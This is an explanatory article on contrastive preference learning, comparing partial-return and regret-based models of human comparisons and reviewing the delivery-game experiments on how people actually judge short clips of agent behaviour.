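# Contrastive preference learning: training policies directly from regret-based human comparisons

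## How do machines usually learn behaviour from human comparisons?

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains a robot or computer program to act, using people's judgements about which of two short recordings shows the better behaviour. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Contrastive Preference Learning* as an alternative to the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a program first converts the judgements into a numerical reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much of that reward as possible. OpenAI used RLHF to train its language model InstructGPT, and other researchers have applied it to video games and simulated robots. Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on simulated robots.

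### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning deals with choosing actions one after another when each choice affects what comes later. Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of

- a set of states, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions open to the agent, which is the robot or program that acts;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after a particular action in the present one;
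- a reward function r(s, a), which attaches a number to taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1, they count equally. The aim is to find an optimal policy, which is one with the highest possible expected return.

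Three more quantities describe how good a state or an action is. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a there and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's normal behaviour in that state.

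Suppose a walk to the station has a reward of −1 per minute, with no discounting, and takes ten minutes if you turn left at the front door and twelve if you turn right. Under a policy of always turning left, the value of standing at the door is −10. Turning right has an action value of −12, so its advantage is −2. Under a policy of always turning right, the value of standing at the door is −12, and turning left has an advantage of +2. An advantage is therefore always relative to a policy. If the policy is optimal, no action can improve on it, so every advantage is zero or negative. Advantages measured against an optimal policy are called optimal advantages, and CPL is built on them.

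### From comparisons to a reward

Someone has to supply the reward function for an MDP. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers did this for a simulated walking figure in Gym-MuJoCo, a standard set of test tasks, by combining terms for staying upright, moving forward and using little effort. A careless formula leads to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward in ways the designer never intended. For many everyday tasks, any formula is hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can often recognise a good performance even when they can't demonstrate it or specify it in numbers.

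The procedure that Christiano and colleagues built on this observation became standard. A person watches two video clips, each one to two seconds long. Each clip shows a segment, a short run of consecutive states and actions from a longer recording. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the pair is left out of the data. The contractors in the study took three to five seconds per answer on average. Comparing clips took hardly longer than comparing single states, and the comparisons were significantly more useful. The two clips generally begin in different states, which makes it less clear what the person is judging. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this but reported that the method still worked.

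To learn from such answers one needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every item a score S and lets the probability depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = logistic(S₁ − S₂)

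Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, and logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the segments have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring segment a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' Elo points to estimate who will win. Many papers on preferences call this formula a Boltzmann model. It allows for human error by giving the worse segment some chance of being chosen, which shrinks as the gap in scores widens.

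Bradley and Terry's formula leaves open what the score of a piece of behaviour should be. The standard answer is its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within the segment:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(sum of r(s, a) over σ₁ − sum of r(s, a) over σ₂)

Some versions discount the later steps of a segment. Christiano and colleagues did not, in effect assuming that people do not care at what point in the segment something good happens.

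Nobody knows the reward function r that would explain a person's answers, so a neural network stands in for it. Training adjusts the network until the formula predicts the recorded answers as well as possible, and the yardstick is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − sum over all pairs of [μ₁ log P(σ₁ preferred) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ preferred)]

The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. Suppose the network's rewards add up to 3 over the first segment and 2 over the second. The predicted probability that the person chose the first is then 0.73. If they did, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If they chose the second, it adds 1.31, and the next training step raises the rewards along the second segment and lowers them along the first. Minimising this loss is the same as finding the reward function that makes the recorded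 answers most probable. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to sort photographs, except that the network has to work out a reward for each step from one judgement on the whole pair of segments.

Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. If two segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both sums equally, so the predicted probabilities don't change. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. They also trained several networks and averaged their predictions, and they assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

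### Optimising the learned reward, and what it costs

In the second phase, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high return under the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues ran the two phases side by side. People compared clips of the policy's latest behaviour while the researchers trained the reward network on those comparisons and the policy on the updated reward. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts, their agents learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which no obvious reward formula exists. Other work uses offline data, a fixed set of recorded behaviour with no chance to try anything new. In that case, researchers fit the reward once, use it to label every recorded step, and train a policy on the labelled data with an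 algorithm designed for offline learning.

The two-phase method works, but Hejna and colleagues argue that its second phase is difficult because of temporal credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of many actions deserves credit for a result.

One family of algorithms, policy gradients, lets the current policy act many times and then raises the probability of actions that preceded high returns. Each return also reflects chance and every other action in the run, so a single action's contribution is hard to isolate. The estimates therefore have high variance, especially on longer tasks. These algorithms also usually need new data generated by the policy during training. When Hejna and colleagues tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, it took 3.84 million extra simulator steps, bringing its total to 25 times the data in the smaller of CPL's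 two datasets.

Another family of algorithms learns Q from the condition that an action's value should equal its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The next state's value is itself an estimate, so the algorithm trains one estimate towards another, which researchers call bootstrapping. An error at one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Because the algorithm also looks for the action with the highest estimated Q, it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. With neural networks, the estimates can also become unstable.

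Bootstrapping also requires more networks. The main two-phase method that Hejna and colleagues tested against CPL was P-IQL, which learns a reward from comparisons and then applies an offline algorithm called Implicit Q-Learning. It trains four functions: a reward, a Q, a V and a policy. On tasks with camera images as input, P-IQL had 9.6 million parameters and CPL had 2.1 million. The same number of training steps on one graphics card took 16.5 hours for P-IQL and 10.2 for CPL. Hejna and colleagues also developed CPL, and they made this comparison in a single set-up. The time saved is useful but modest, and the larger benefit is probably having fewer parts to tune.

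Errors in the learned reward make all of this harder, because optimisation favours whatever the reward network overrates. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that learning from comparisons is especially prone to this problem because each answer carries so little information, and that it leads to inflated values and a worse policy. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect on two simulated walker tasks, where rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model bunched towards the middle of the range, far from the true rewards. Using them in place of the true rewards gave substantially lower returns.

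Researchers have often made learning from human comparisons less demanding by narrowing the problem. In language model training, they commonly treat a conversation as one prompt, one response and one reward, which removes most of the credit assignment, the work of determining which actions led to the reward. In robot control, they have mostly given the policy a short list of measurements instead of camera images.

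### How common the partial-return assumption still is

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, cited a dozen works that scored segments by partial return and wrote that nearly all recent research of this kind did the same. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) still describes partial return as the assumption behind most of the literature, although its own method adds to each segment's score an estimate of what would follow its last step. *PrefO2O* (2026) fits its reward model to summed segment rewards, as described above. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists regret alongside partial return as one of two mainstream preference models.

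Recent theory also relies on the assumption. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study an algorithm that fits a reward to comparisons and optimises a policy for it on recorded data. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to H²√(C/n), where H is the number of steps in the task, n the number of comparisons, and C a measure of how poorly the recordings cover what the best policy would do. Doubling the length of the task therefore requires about sixteen times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, ignoring constants from the preference model. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study agents that must infer the full state because they cannot observe it. Their bound on the error in the learned reward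 combines a term that vanishes with more comparisons, a term due to an inaccurate model of the environment, and a bias from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable.

Both results assume that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to summed rewards or features. The assumption is milder in Ren and Xie's setting than in Christiano's, because Ren and Xie compare complete runs from the same starting point, and the summed rewards of a complete run include everything there is to gain. Christiano's comparisons use clips of one or two seconds, and the summed rewards of a clip from the middle of a task leave out whatever happens next.

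CPL scores a segment by its regret, the amount by which its actions fall short of optimal ones, instead of by its partial return. It then fits the policy directly to the comparisons by supervised learning, without a reward model, value functions or reinforcement learning.

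## Why score a segment by its regret instead of its reward?

Knox and colleagues proposed the regret score in the same 2022 paper that criticised partial return. They kept the Bradley–Terry formula and replaced only the scores inside it. For one step, regret is the difference between the best expected return available in a state and the expected return if the agent takes a particular action there and acts optimally afterwards:

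regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −A*(s, a)

The asterisk marks values under an optimal policy, so A* is the optimal advantage. The best action in a state has a regret of zero, and every worse action has a positive regret. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps:

regret(σ) = sum of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] over σ

Less regret is better, so the preference model subtracts in the opposite order from the partial-return version:

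P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

A hidden reward function still lies behind a person's answers, because V* and Q* both depend on it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which an agent on a grid loses 1 point for every move until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves towards the goal, and the other shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. But each wrong move lowers the expected return by 2 points, because the agent loses one point for the move itself and another for the extra step needed to get back. The bad clip therefore has a regret of 4 and the good clip a regret of 0, which gives the good clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

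The same thing happens wherever the reward stays constant until the end. Knox and colleagues list chess, go, football and any task where the aim is to finish quickly.

### What regret adds to the partial return

If the task is deterministic, meaning that each action in a state always leads to the same next state, there is a simpler way to write regret. The action value is then the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, Q*(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + V*(s₁). For a segment of two steps, the regret is

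[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)]

and the two V*(s₁) terms cancel. In a longer segment every intermediate value cancels in the same way, as the sections of a telescope slide into one another, and only the two ends remain:

regret(σ) = V*(start state) − (partial return + V*(end state))

In the grid example, suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, in a state with a value of −5. Moving two steps away from the goal leaves the agent seven steps from it, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Moving two steps towards the goal leaves the agent three steps from it, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.

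Partial return is therefore one of three terms. The end-state value accounts for what the segment leads to, and the start-state value removes credit or blame for where the agent began. Without the start-state value, an agent that starts three steps from the goal and takes one step the wrong way would score −1 − 4 = −5, while one that starts ten steps away and takes one step the right way would score −1 − 9 = −10. The worse behaviour would get the better score because the agent started closer to the goal.

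With a discount factor γ, each step's regret has weight γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start of the segment. The intermediate values still cancel, and the end-state value has weight γᵏ for a segment of k steps. Hejna and colleagues use this discounted version in CPL.

Knox and colleagues also describe a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip, the car starts in safety and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts close to crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 1. The first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1, so the partial-return model ranks the first clip higher, but only because the recording stops before the 100-point loss. The first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second clip has a start value of −1, since a scrape was the best the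 driver could still manage, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

Hejna and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sparse reward, where the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. Two clips that stop short of the goal both have a partial return of 0, even if one agent walked towards the goal and the other walked away. Regret separates these clips if the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and a start five steps from the goal, two steps away give a regret of about 0.23 and two steps towards it give none. With γ = 1, both clips have zero regret if the agent can always turn round, because a detour doesn't reduce the return it can still earn.

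That gap is still small, so the better clip has only a 56 per cent chance of being preferred. If the goal paid 20 points instead of 1, the chance would be about 99 per cent. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes how consistent people's choices are under the model.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models that reason in steps. It points out that a partial-return score counts only what an unfinished attempt has earned so far, while people tend to imagine where the attempt is heading.

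The two models agree in the special case where transitions are deterministic and both segments begin in the same state and end in terminal states. The start values then cancel, and the end values are zero because no more reward follows, so only the partial returns are left. Comparisons between complete runs often come close to this case. The experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) use summed rewards to simulate human answers. They compare complete runs because such answers would not match human judgement on short segments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the single-step decisions common in language model training also effectively remove the differences between preference models.

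### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The telescoped formula works only if the result of each action is certain. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a one in 200 chance of paying 100 points. The expected prize is half a point, so buying has an action value of −0.5. Not buying is the best decision and has a value of 0, so by the general definition, buying has a regret of 0.5 whether or not the ticket wins.

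The telescoped formula uses what actually happened. A losing ticket gets a regret of 0 − (−1) = 1 and a winning ticket gets 0 − 99 = −99. A negative regret means that a bad decision has scored better than a perfect one. Knox and colleagues restore the general definition by adding back the effect of luck, which is the difference between the result and its expected value:

luck = [r + V*(next state)] − Q*(s, a)

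For the winning ticket, luck is 99 − (−0.5) = 99.5, and adding it to the telescoped regret of −99 gives 0.5. For the losing ticket, luck is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5, and adding it to the telescoped regret of 1 also gives 0.5. Both tickets have the same regret under the general definition because it scores the decision, while the telescoped formula scores the result.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the telescoped formula as a separate preference model and call it change in expected return. In their example, a delivery vehicle moves on a grid with tunnels. When it enters one tunnel it comes out of another at random, and one exit leads to a collision with a 50-point penalty. Far from the goal, a tunnel can be worth the risk. Close to the goal, entering one is a mistake, though the vehicle may still come out in a good place. Change in expected return favours the path with the better result, even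 if regret would favour another path for its better decisions.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can compare segments by partial return or by regret, and that their training or the wording of the question can influence which they use. Both kinds of answer are informative. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret shows that buying a ticket is a poor choice. The distinction matters for CPL because CPL relies on the general definition of regret. If raters favor lucky results, CPL will treat their answers as evidence that the preceding decisions were good.

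### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues also compared how much a learner could find out from each model's answers, using a property called identifiability. Suppose a data set contains every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, and the preference model labels each pair infinitely many times. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that fits this data as well as possible has the same set of optimal policies as the combination that produced the labels. The learned reward itself may differ from the original.

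They proved that the regret model is identifiable. The proof runs as follows.

1. With unlimited data, a reward function that fits as well as possible must give the same preference probability as the original for every pair of segments.
2. These probabilities rank the segments from lowest to highest regret, because a segment with less regret always has more than a 50 per cent chance.
3. Regret can't fall below zero, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach zero. These segments are therefore at the top of the ranking.
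4. Every optimal action in every state appears in at least one of these segments, so the top of the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each state.
5. An optimal policy is one that uses only such actions. Two reward functions that produce the same ranking must therefore have the same optimal policies.

The proof holds for the logistic function and for any other formula that gives the segment with less regret more than a 50 per cent chance of being preferred and gives segments with equal regret 50 per cent each. This includes a formula in which the person never makes a mistake. The proof fails for partial return at the third step, because the segment that collects the most reward in a few steps may not belong to the best long-term behaviour. Knox and colleagues identified three settings in which partial return fails.

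Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky one, which has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 points, and the safe one is better if it is 9. A person who compares clips by partial return, the total reward in each clip, and never makes a mistake ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. The answers are the same and can't be used to tell which action is better. If the person compares clips by regret instead, they prefer both the winning and losing risky clips to the safe clip when the prize is 11, and the safe clip to both when it is 9.

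Partial return ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much better one is than another, and decisions under risk require both. The telescoped formula has the same weakness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory of utility also distinguishes between ranking outcomes and measuring the differences between them.

In theory, human error can supply the missing information. Under the logistic formula, a person would choose the safe clip over the winning one about 17 times in a million if the prize were 11 and about 123 times in a million if it were 9, so a learner with unlimited data could work out the size of the prize. Knox and colleagues object that the method then depends on people making errors in exactly the pattern the formula specifies.

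The problem also arises without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a task immediately for −10 points or take a two-step detour to the exit. The detour is better if the agent loses 4 points per step and worse if it loses 6. People comparing single steps prefer a detour step to the immediate exit in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such an example for any fixed segment length.

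When runs of a task can end at different times, adding a constant to every reward can change the best behaviour, but comparisons of partial return can't detect the constant. On the grid where each move loses 1 point, adding 2 points to every move makes each move gain 1 point, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. Both rewards fit the comparisons equally well, however many comparisons there are and whether or not people make mistakes. If people compared clips by regret, the two rewards would rank the clips in opposite orders, so the comparisons would rule out the wrong reward. Knox and colleagues think this problem may partly explain why researchers often make every run of a task last the same number of steps.

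The discount factor doesn't affect the partial return of a one-step segment, because the first reward always has a weight of 1, but it can change which action is best. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait one step for 2 points. With γ = 0.4 it should take the point, since 2 points later are worth only 0.8, but with γ = 0.9 it should wait. The one-step rewards are the same in both cases, but the regrets differ because V* and Q* include the discount factor. This matters for language models, where the usual comparison covers a single response.

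These results have limits. The proof for the first setting shows that failure occurs in some tasks, but many tasks don't have this problem. Each model is also assessed on answers it generated itself, so the theorem shows what people's answers could reveal if they followed regret, and whether they do is a separate question. No real data set contains every pair of segments. CPL's proof that it recovers the optimal policy still relies on the theorem, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites it in a study of agents with several goals.

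### What the model assumes about people

Knox and colleagues name three assumptions behind the regret model. The first, which the partial-return model shares, is that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, known in economics and psychology as the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The second is that people can recognise optimal behaviour, and the third is that they value good decisions above lucky results.

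The second assumption is the most demanding. Methods that learn from demonstrations often make a similar assumption, that the demonstrator acts almost optimally. But the regret model requires people to know, at least roughly, the best action in every state of a clip, which is harder in tasks they don't know well.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of a rater who misunderstands the environment. A robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it moving one step to the left, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Moving left leads to a dead end, but the rater believes that the robot will reappear on the right-hand side, close to the treasure, and so prefers the first clip. A learner that knows the grid and assumes that the rater does too can explain this preference only by wrongly inferring a large reward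 on the left.

Their alternative is the bootstrapped return: the partial return plus the value the person believes the end state has. The learner fits the reward and this value separately, so the rater's mistaken hopes for the left-hand side affect the value and the reward remains correct. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two main conditions: a reward function can express what the person wants, and the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. Assmus and colleagues also look for a middle way, with a score that accounts for what follows the last step. They argue that it avoids the main problem with partial return and requires people to know much less about the environment than regret does.

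CPL fits only a policy, so it cannot represent a rater's mistaken beliefs separately. If raters wrongly think the left-hand route is best, the policy will learn to go left.

A rater who knows the environment perfectly may still be wrong to judge segments by comparing them with optimal behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will steer imperfectly, a rater who prefers that road may teach the car to drive where it is likely to fall off. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal advantage in the formula with the advantage under the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow.

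They conclude that raters should judge against optimal behaviour if there are unlimited error-free comparisons and the agent can represent any policy. If comparisons are limited, or the agent can't learn the best policy, a rater who expects less of the agent may lead it to a better policy.

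## Do people's comparisons follow regret?

Knox and colleagues proved what people's answers would reveal if those answers followed regret. They also tested whether real answers do, by asking people to compare short drives in a delivery game. They had set the reward for every move, so they could calculate each drive's partial return and regret and check which matched the answers better.

### The delivery game

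A van moves one cell at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Any other move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on a cell adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them.

The two preference models can make opposite predictions in this game. Suppose the van is ten moves from the destination on ordinary road, and the next cell in the wrong direction has a coin. One clip shows the van making three moves towards the destination, which loses 3 points. Another shows it driving to the coin, back, and to the coin's cell again, which loses only 1 point. The partial-return model therefore gives the coin clip an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. But after the first clip the van can still finish with 41 points, the best possible total from the start,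 while after the coin clip it can finish with at most 39. The coin clip has a regret of 2 and the other has none, so the regret model gives the coin clip a 12 per cent chance.

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. Workers had to live in the United States and have an approval rating of at least 99 per cent over at least 100 earlier jobs. Each received $5. The instructions expressed the points as dollars and told people to maximise the van's earnings. People then drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and played two rounds on the study's map. Next, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

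Of the 143 participants, 58 scored too low on a questionnaire about the rules. Another 35 preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The researchers removed both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs of clips. The results therefore describe the roughly one-third of participants who understood the game and paid attention.

### How well each model predicted the answers

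Knox and colleagues scored each model's predictions with the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. They fitted one scaling factor per model, because nobody knows how strongly people react to a one-point difference. They fitted it on nine-tenths of the answers, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every answer. The last column of the table converts the loss into the average (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to people's actual answers.

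| Preference model | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither model was much better than chance at predicting a single answer. The choice of clips probably explains part of this. The researchers started with nearly 30 million possible pairs and chose many because the two models disagree on them. These pairs help tell the models apart, but people's answers to them may be harder to predict than answers to the pairs a robot's trainer would normally show. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any model.

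The weighted mix has a separate weight for each of the three terms in the telescoped regret formula: the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the partial-return model, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 give the regret model. The weights that fitted the answers best were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. So people cared almost as much about where a clip led as about what the van earned during it, but they corrected for the starting position only about half as much as regret requires. CPL assumes the full correction, so if raters partly prefer a clip because it started in a good place, CPL will treat that preference as evidence that the actions were good.

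Knox and colleagues also tested whether people consider more than partial return. They looked at pairs in which the first clip earned exactly 1 point less than the second. The partial-return model predicts the same probability of choosing the first clip in all of these pairs. But people chose the first clip more often when it had done more to improve the van's position, measured by the change in state value between the start and end of the clip. The same was true when the gap was 2 points. In both groups the rank correlation was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For other gaps, people's answers varied too little to run the test.

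### Policies learned from the answers

The researchers then used each model to learn a reward function from the answers, computed the best policy for that reward, and scored that policy with the true rewards. A score of 0 equals random driving and 1 is optimal. They counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's average score was almost always a little higher. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant at all five set sizes tested except the smallest, about 18 answers.

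The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. On the 1,437 answers from their first round, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. The two clips in each pair in that round had the same number of ordinary moves. Such data can't determine whether an extra move should add or subtract points under partial return, for the reason given in the previous section. The second round added pairs in which one clip ended early. When the researchers removed only those pairs, the partial-return model scored −12.7 again. This failure shows that partial return is a poor basis for learning from such clips, but it is little evidence about how people judge them.

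The weighted mix predicted people's answers best, but the regret model's policies were near-optimal at least as often at every set size, so a model that predicts people's answers slightly better won't necessarily produce better behaviour.

Knox and colleagues also used computer-generated answers on 100 random maps, with each model learning from answers it generated itself. With 30 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. When the researchers swapped the answers, using the regret model on answers generated from partial return worked worse than the reverse. Wrongly assuming regret may therefore do more harm than wrongly assuming partial return, so it matters more for CPL how people really judge.

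### Later raters, with and without coaching

The 2022 study used one small map on which each move always had the same result, and the researchers taught people the rewards before asking for their judgements. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues returned to the delivery game to test whether they could influence people to follow a particular preference model. Each experiment had a control group and groups that the researchers steered towards partial return or regret. The control groups provide new evidence about how people answer without steering.

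The researchers tried four ways of steering people:

- They showed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, let them practise with feedback, and told them to judge by it.
- They gave the same training in the delivery game but then asked for comparisons in a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth.
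- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people chose the clip that scored better under each model. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group steered towards that model.

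| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on screen | 39 to 43 in the main round | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four control groups agreed with regret more often than with partial return. However, the control group in the first experiment is probably the same 50 people as in the 2022 study. It had 42 people in one round and 8 in another, and both papers describe the same payment, the same recruitment rules and the same mistake of not showing people the consent form. Everyone in the first experiment saw an "opportunity cost" figure, another name for regret, while practising. If the group is the same, the people in the 2022 study had been shown a measure of regret before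 they gave their answers, which may have influenced them.

The other control groups, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research subjects, are better evidence. According to the main text, one of these groups had the same training as people in the first experiment, but the detailed description of their practice session mentions only the "score so far", which is the partial return. If they saw only that score, their preference for regret is more striking, because they had learned about the rival quantity. In the experiment that trained people in the same game, the control group agreed with regret 68.8 per cent of the time, not far below the 75.4 per cent for people who had just learned to calculate it.

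These groups were small, and the researchers again removed many people, dropping 19 of 49 participants from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment. Their statistical tests also treat every answer as a separate observation, although ten people giving 50 answers each provide less information than 500 people giving one each. Both clips in a pair started from the same cell, which makes the start-state value irrelevant, so these experiments can't show whether people correct for the starting position only half as much as regret requires.

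Attempts to steer people's answers towards partial return or regret had mixed results. Showing the scores or training people in the same game clearly moved their answers towards either model. The new question moved answers towards partial return but had no significant effect on agreement with regret. Training people in one game and testing them in another worked for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a new game. They also note that the control group already agreed with regret so often that there was little room for improvement.

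The learned policies mostly improved too. The regret model produced near-optimal driving more often when it learned from the answers of people trained in regret than from the control group's answers. Training people in partial return did not help in the same-game experiment, even though they followed their training. The clips came from random moves, and too few pairs included a clip that reached the destination early. After the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers, the partial-return model did better.

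Researchers who want to use CPL may therefore gain little from rewording the question they ask people. Teaching people to judge regret might help if the practice task resembles the real one, but the researchers need to know the practice task's reward to do this.

### Good decisions or good luck?

The experiments above can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes, because every move had only one possible result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on a map with the random tunnels described earlier.

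The control group chose the clip with the better outcome 67.8 per cent of the time and the clip with the better decisions 65.9 per cent of the time. With ten people, the difference is too small to favour either explanation. Asking which path reflected better decision-making lowered agreement with regret to 61.2 per cent, though the drop wasn't significant. Another group saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers wrote to draw attention to where the van ended up. This question made people's answers fit the regret model significantly better but barely changed their fit with the outcome model.

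CPL assumes that people judge decisions, but the evidence doesn't yet show this for tasks where chance matters.

### Can people judge against a policy they don't know?

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately designed their game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would find it hard to work out the best route from most cells. Many people in the study therefore can't have known the optimal policy exactly, yet regret still predicted their answers better than partial return did. People may need only a rough sense of good driving for their comparisons to follow regret.

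The later experiments support this view. People who had learned to calculate regret and then moved to a new game found it harder to concentrate than people who had learned partial return, rating the difficulty 2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale. They also rated their ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. But they reported agreeing more often with the rule they had been taught, at 6.6 against 4.8. People seem to find regret a sensible standard and often follow it by intuition, even though calculating it is tiring.

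Still, these people had an easy job because they had advantages that someone judging a robot arm lacks. They knew the value of every coin and sheep, had driven the van themselves, and could see the whole map.

People may instead judge a clip by what the agent they are watching is likely to do next, as in Dandekar and colleagues' model. Assmus and colleagues similarly assume that people need to understand only how the agent behaves and what its actions lead to, and they argue that people can learn this by watching.

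The delivery experiments can't test this because the clips didn't come from a particular agent. Knox and colleagues generated every possible sequence of three moves, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly used random moves. People couldn't learn a driver's habits from these clips, so they may have assumed that the van would drive sensibly afterward. If they had watched a half-trained robot that kept dropping things, they might have expected it to continue.

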